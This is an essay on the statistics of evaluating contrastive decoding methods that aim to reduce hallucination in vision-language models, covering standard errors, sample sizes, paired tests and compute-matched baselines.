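Bendre and colleagues measured a CHAIR-S of 57.4 for direct sampling and 57.2 for VCD, using 500 captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B. CHAIR-S is the percentage of captions that contain a false object, so its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is that percentage written as a fraction and n is the number of captions. For direct sampling, this is √(0.574 × 0.426/500), or 2.2 percentage points.

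If the two scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of 2.2 × √2 = 3.1 points, and the 95% confidence interval (±1.96 standard errors) would run from −6.3 to +5.9. VCD may have lowered CHAIR-S by 6 points or raised it by almost as much, so this comparison doesn't show whether VCD helps.

Scores from the same images are not independent, because some pictures are hard for every method. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models question by question. On many benchmarks, the standard error of the difference was about as large as that of a single score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, it is approximately

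n = 7.85 × V / δ²

where V is the variance of the difference on one question. By Wang's rule, V is about p(1 − p), or 0.25 for a CHAIR-S near 50%.

| True difference in CHAIR-S | Images needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 200 |
| 5 points | 800 |
| 3 points | 2,200 |
| 2 points | 4,900 |
| 1 point | 19,600 |

With the usual 500 images, a test can reliably detect only differences of 6 points or more. MSCOCO has tens of thousands of annotated images, so a larger sample is possible. Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the rule may fit captions less well. A pilot run on the tuning images would give a better estimate of V, roughly the share of images on which the two methods get different results.

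Showing that a method makes no difference also takes a large sample. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence bounds, which are limits set in advance on how large a difference can be and still count as negligible. If the bound is 2 points, the whole confidence interval must lie between −2 and +2. Even if the measured difference is zero, that takes about 2,400 images when V is 0.25.

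### Counting the answers that change

A better test ignores the questions on which both methods are right or both are wrong. On the 2,000 single-answer questions in CONCOR, VCD made 100 right answers wrong and 62 wrong answers right. If VCD had no effect on accuracy, each of these 162 changes would be equally likely to go either way. The difference between the two counts would then have a standard error of √162, or 12.7. The actual difference is 38, which is 3.0 standard errors.

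Comparing only the two accuracies, 71.1% and 69.2%, would have given a much weaker result. If they are treated as independent, their difference of 1.9 points has a standard error of 1.4 points, so it is only 1.3 standard errors from zero. The paired test gives a stronger result from the same data because it uses the answers to individual questions.

| Method | Right answers made wrong | Wrong answers made right | Net gain in accuracy | Standard errors from zero |
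|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 100 | 62 | −1.9 points | −3.0 |
| ICD | 8 | 135 | +6.4 points | 10.6 |
| SID | 81 | 288 | +10.4 points | 10.8 |
| AvisC | 15 | 255 | +12.0 points | 14.6 |

ICD's gain is much smaller than SID's but about as certain, because ICD changed very few correct answers to wrong ones. The last column measures only the evidence against chance, so sharpening could still explain the gains.

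The square-root rule is unreliable when few answers change. If a method spoils 2 answers and corrects 8, the rule puts the difference at 1.9 standard errors, close to the usual threshold. But ten fair coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven, in either direction, 11% of the time.

The same count works for CHAIR-S, with images in place of questions. CHAIR-I needs a different procedure, such as a bootstrap, because it divides one total by another and captions differ in how many objects they mention. Researchers can draw 500 images at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, compute the difference between the two decoding methods' CHAIR-I on that sample, and repeat this several thousand times. The spread of the differences gives the confidence interval.

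Eight runs allow many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. With seven comparisons on each of three models, the probability of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be about two in three if the tests were independent. Researchers should choose their main comparison beforehand and correct the others for multiple comparisons. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that runs paired tests and makes these corrections.

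A useful check is to run direct sampling twice with different seeds (the numbers that start the random draws) and analyse the second run as if it were a new method. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes such a null test. If these tests show significant differences more often than the significance level allows, the error bars are too small.

### Repeated runs and related questions

Many papers report the spread over a few runs, which measures only the randomness of token sampling. Djire and colleagues ran every method three times and reported a Python hallucination rate of 19.3 ± 0.00 for greedy decoding. The spread is zero because greedy decoding produces the same output each time, but another 1,000 programming tasks would have given a different rate.

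The right error bar depends on whether a claim is about accuracy on a fixed benchmark or on the wider population of similar questions. Claims about hallucination are nearly always about the wider population. NIST, the US standards institute, makes this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report recommends considering mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question as well as overall performance.

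When questions are scarce, it helps to sample several answers per question. In an example from Miller, where questions range evenly from impossible to certain, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, however many answers are sampled. For captions, where images are plentiful, one caption for each of 2,000 images is more informative than four captions for each of 500.

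More runs do not correct an unfair comparison. Wang warns about averaging when the variable under test changes how sharp the distribution is, as contrastive decoding often does. Averaging over 100 seeds would measure the benefit of sharpening precisely, but it wouldn't separate it from the benefit of better recognition.

Researchers don't need to repeat runs on yes-or-no questions if the model answers in the first token. They can save the logits from the original and weakened passes once and use them to compute the expected scores of all eight runs. They should save logits for the whole vocabulary, because the model may spell "yes" in several ways and unconstrained sampling can draw a token that is neither answer.

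Standard errors need to account for questions that share a picture, because a model that misreads a dark photograph may get several questions about it wrong. Miller recalculated the standard errors for three text benchmarks with related questions. The correct values were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1 times as large as those calculated as if every question were independent.

POPE's 9,000 MSCOCO questions include the same 1,500 questions about present objects three times, and under greedy decoding the repeats add no information. With the plain model's rates from Bendre and colleagues, the standard error is 0.36 points if all 9,000 questions are treated as independent, but 0.57 points if the repeated questions are counted once. Neither figure accounts for questions that share an image.

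The simplest remedy is to subtract the plain model's number of correct answers from the method's for each image, then compute the standard error from the 500 differences. Bendre and colleagues did the equivalent for their confidence intervals by resampling whole images. Chen and colleagues combined the five option orders into one result per image, so they correctly counted 2,000 questions rather than 10,000.

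### Using the second pass for something else

A contrastive method should also beat other uses of the same computation. SID needs less computation than VCD because its weakened pass shares the early layers and keeps only 100 of LLaVA's 576 image tokens. Researchers should measure the time per answer on the same machine, since the amount of computation can be a misleading guide to it. When Shi and colleagues contrasted a 7-billion-parameter model with one of 1.1 billion, the second model added about 16% to the parameters but about 40% to the time.

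Beam search is an obvious method to include in the comparison. In Shi and colleagues' tests, it took 1.13 to 1.41 times as long as greedy decoding, depending on text length. It is also the proper baseline for methods built on it, such as OPERA. Zhang and colleagues found that, compared with plain beam search, OPERA lowered CHAIR-S from 47.8 to 45.2 on LLaVA-1.5, from 43.6 to 39.6 on Qwen-VL-Chat and from 27.0 to 24.0 on DeepSeek-VL-Chat. Compared with greedy decoding, the reductions were only 2.2, 0 and 1.8 points.

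Another option is to sample several answers and take a vote. Llama 2 7B Chat solved 36.9% of the GSM8K mathematics problems with a vote over 20 answers, compared with 28.8% for the best deterministic method and 26.5% for contrastive decoding. Generating 20 answers takes far more computation than generating one contrastive answer. If contrastive decoding doubles the computation per answer, a fair test would compare a vote over 20 plain answers with a vote over 10 contrastive ones. On yes-or-no questions, voting only approximates the greedy answer and uses more computation.

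One could also use the extra computation to run a larger model. One pass of LLaVA-1.5-13B takes roughly as much computation as two passes of the 7B version. On CONCOR, the 13B model scored 87.2% without a contrast, while the 7B model scored 83.1% with AvisC, the best method for that model. However, the 13B model needs nearly twice the memory, and larger models don't always do better. InstructBLIP's 13B version did much worse than its 7B version.

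### When variety matters

Greedy decoding is the wrong target when users want varied text. When Shi and colleagues had Llama 2's 7B base model continue news articles, greedy decoding scored 40.1 for resemblance to human text, while temperature sampling scored 95.4.

In such cases, the comparison should hold variety equal. Researchers can generate five captions per image, measure how many words each pair shares, and plot the hallucination rate against this overlap for the plain model at several temperatures. A contrastive method is useful if its hallucination rate is lower than the plain model's at the same overlap. If its result lies on the plain model's curve, lowering the temperature would give the same overlap and hallucination rate without a second pass.

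### A smaller version

The full set of eight caption runs takes about as much compute as 11 plain runs, because three of them need a second pass. Each run needs about 2,200 images to detect a 3-point difference.

A group can answer the main questions with about half the work by doing four runs: greedy decoding with and without the contrast, and constrained sampling with and without it. The greedy pair tests whether the contrast improves the choice of words, and the sampling pair tests what it adds to the constraint for someone who has to sample. If the sampling pair shows a gain but the greedy pair doesn't, the temperature-matched run should come next. A group that has room for only two runs should do the greedy pair.

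Yes-or-no tests don't need a reduced version, because the saved logits provide every run for the price of two passes per question.

Researchers should publish a file with one row per image and method. For captions, each row should give the number of true and false object mentions, the share of annotated objects mentioned, and the caption's length. For yes-or-no tests, it should give the model's answer to each question. Others can then run paired tests, apply corrected labels, or add results for a new method on the same images.
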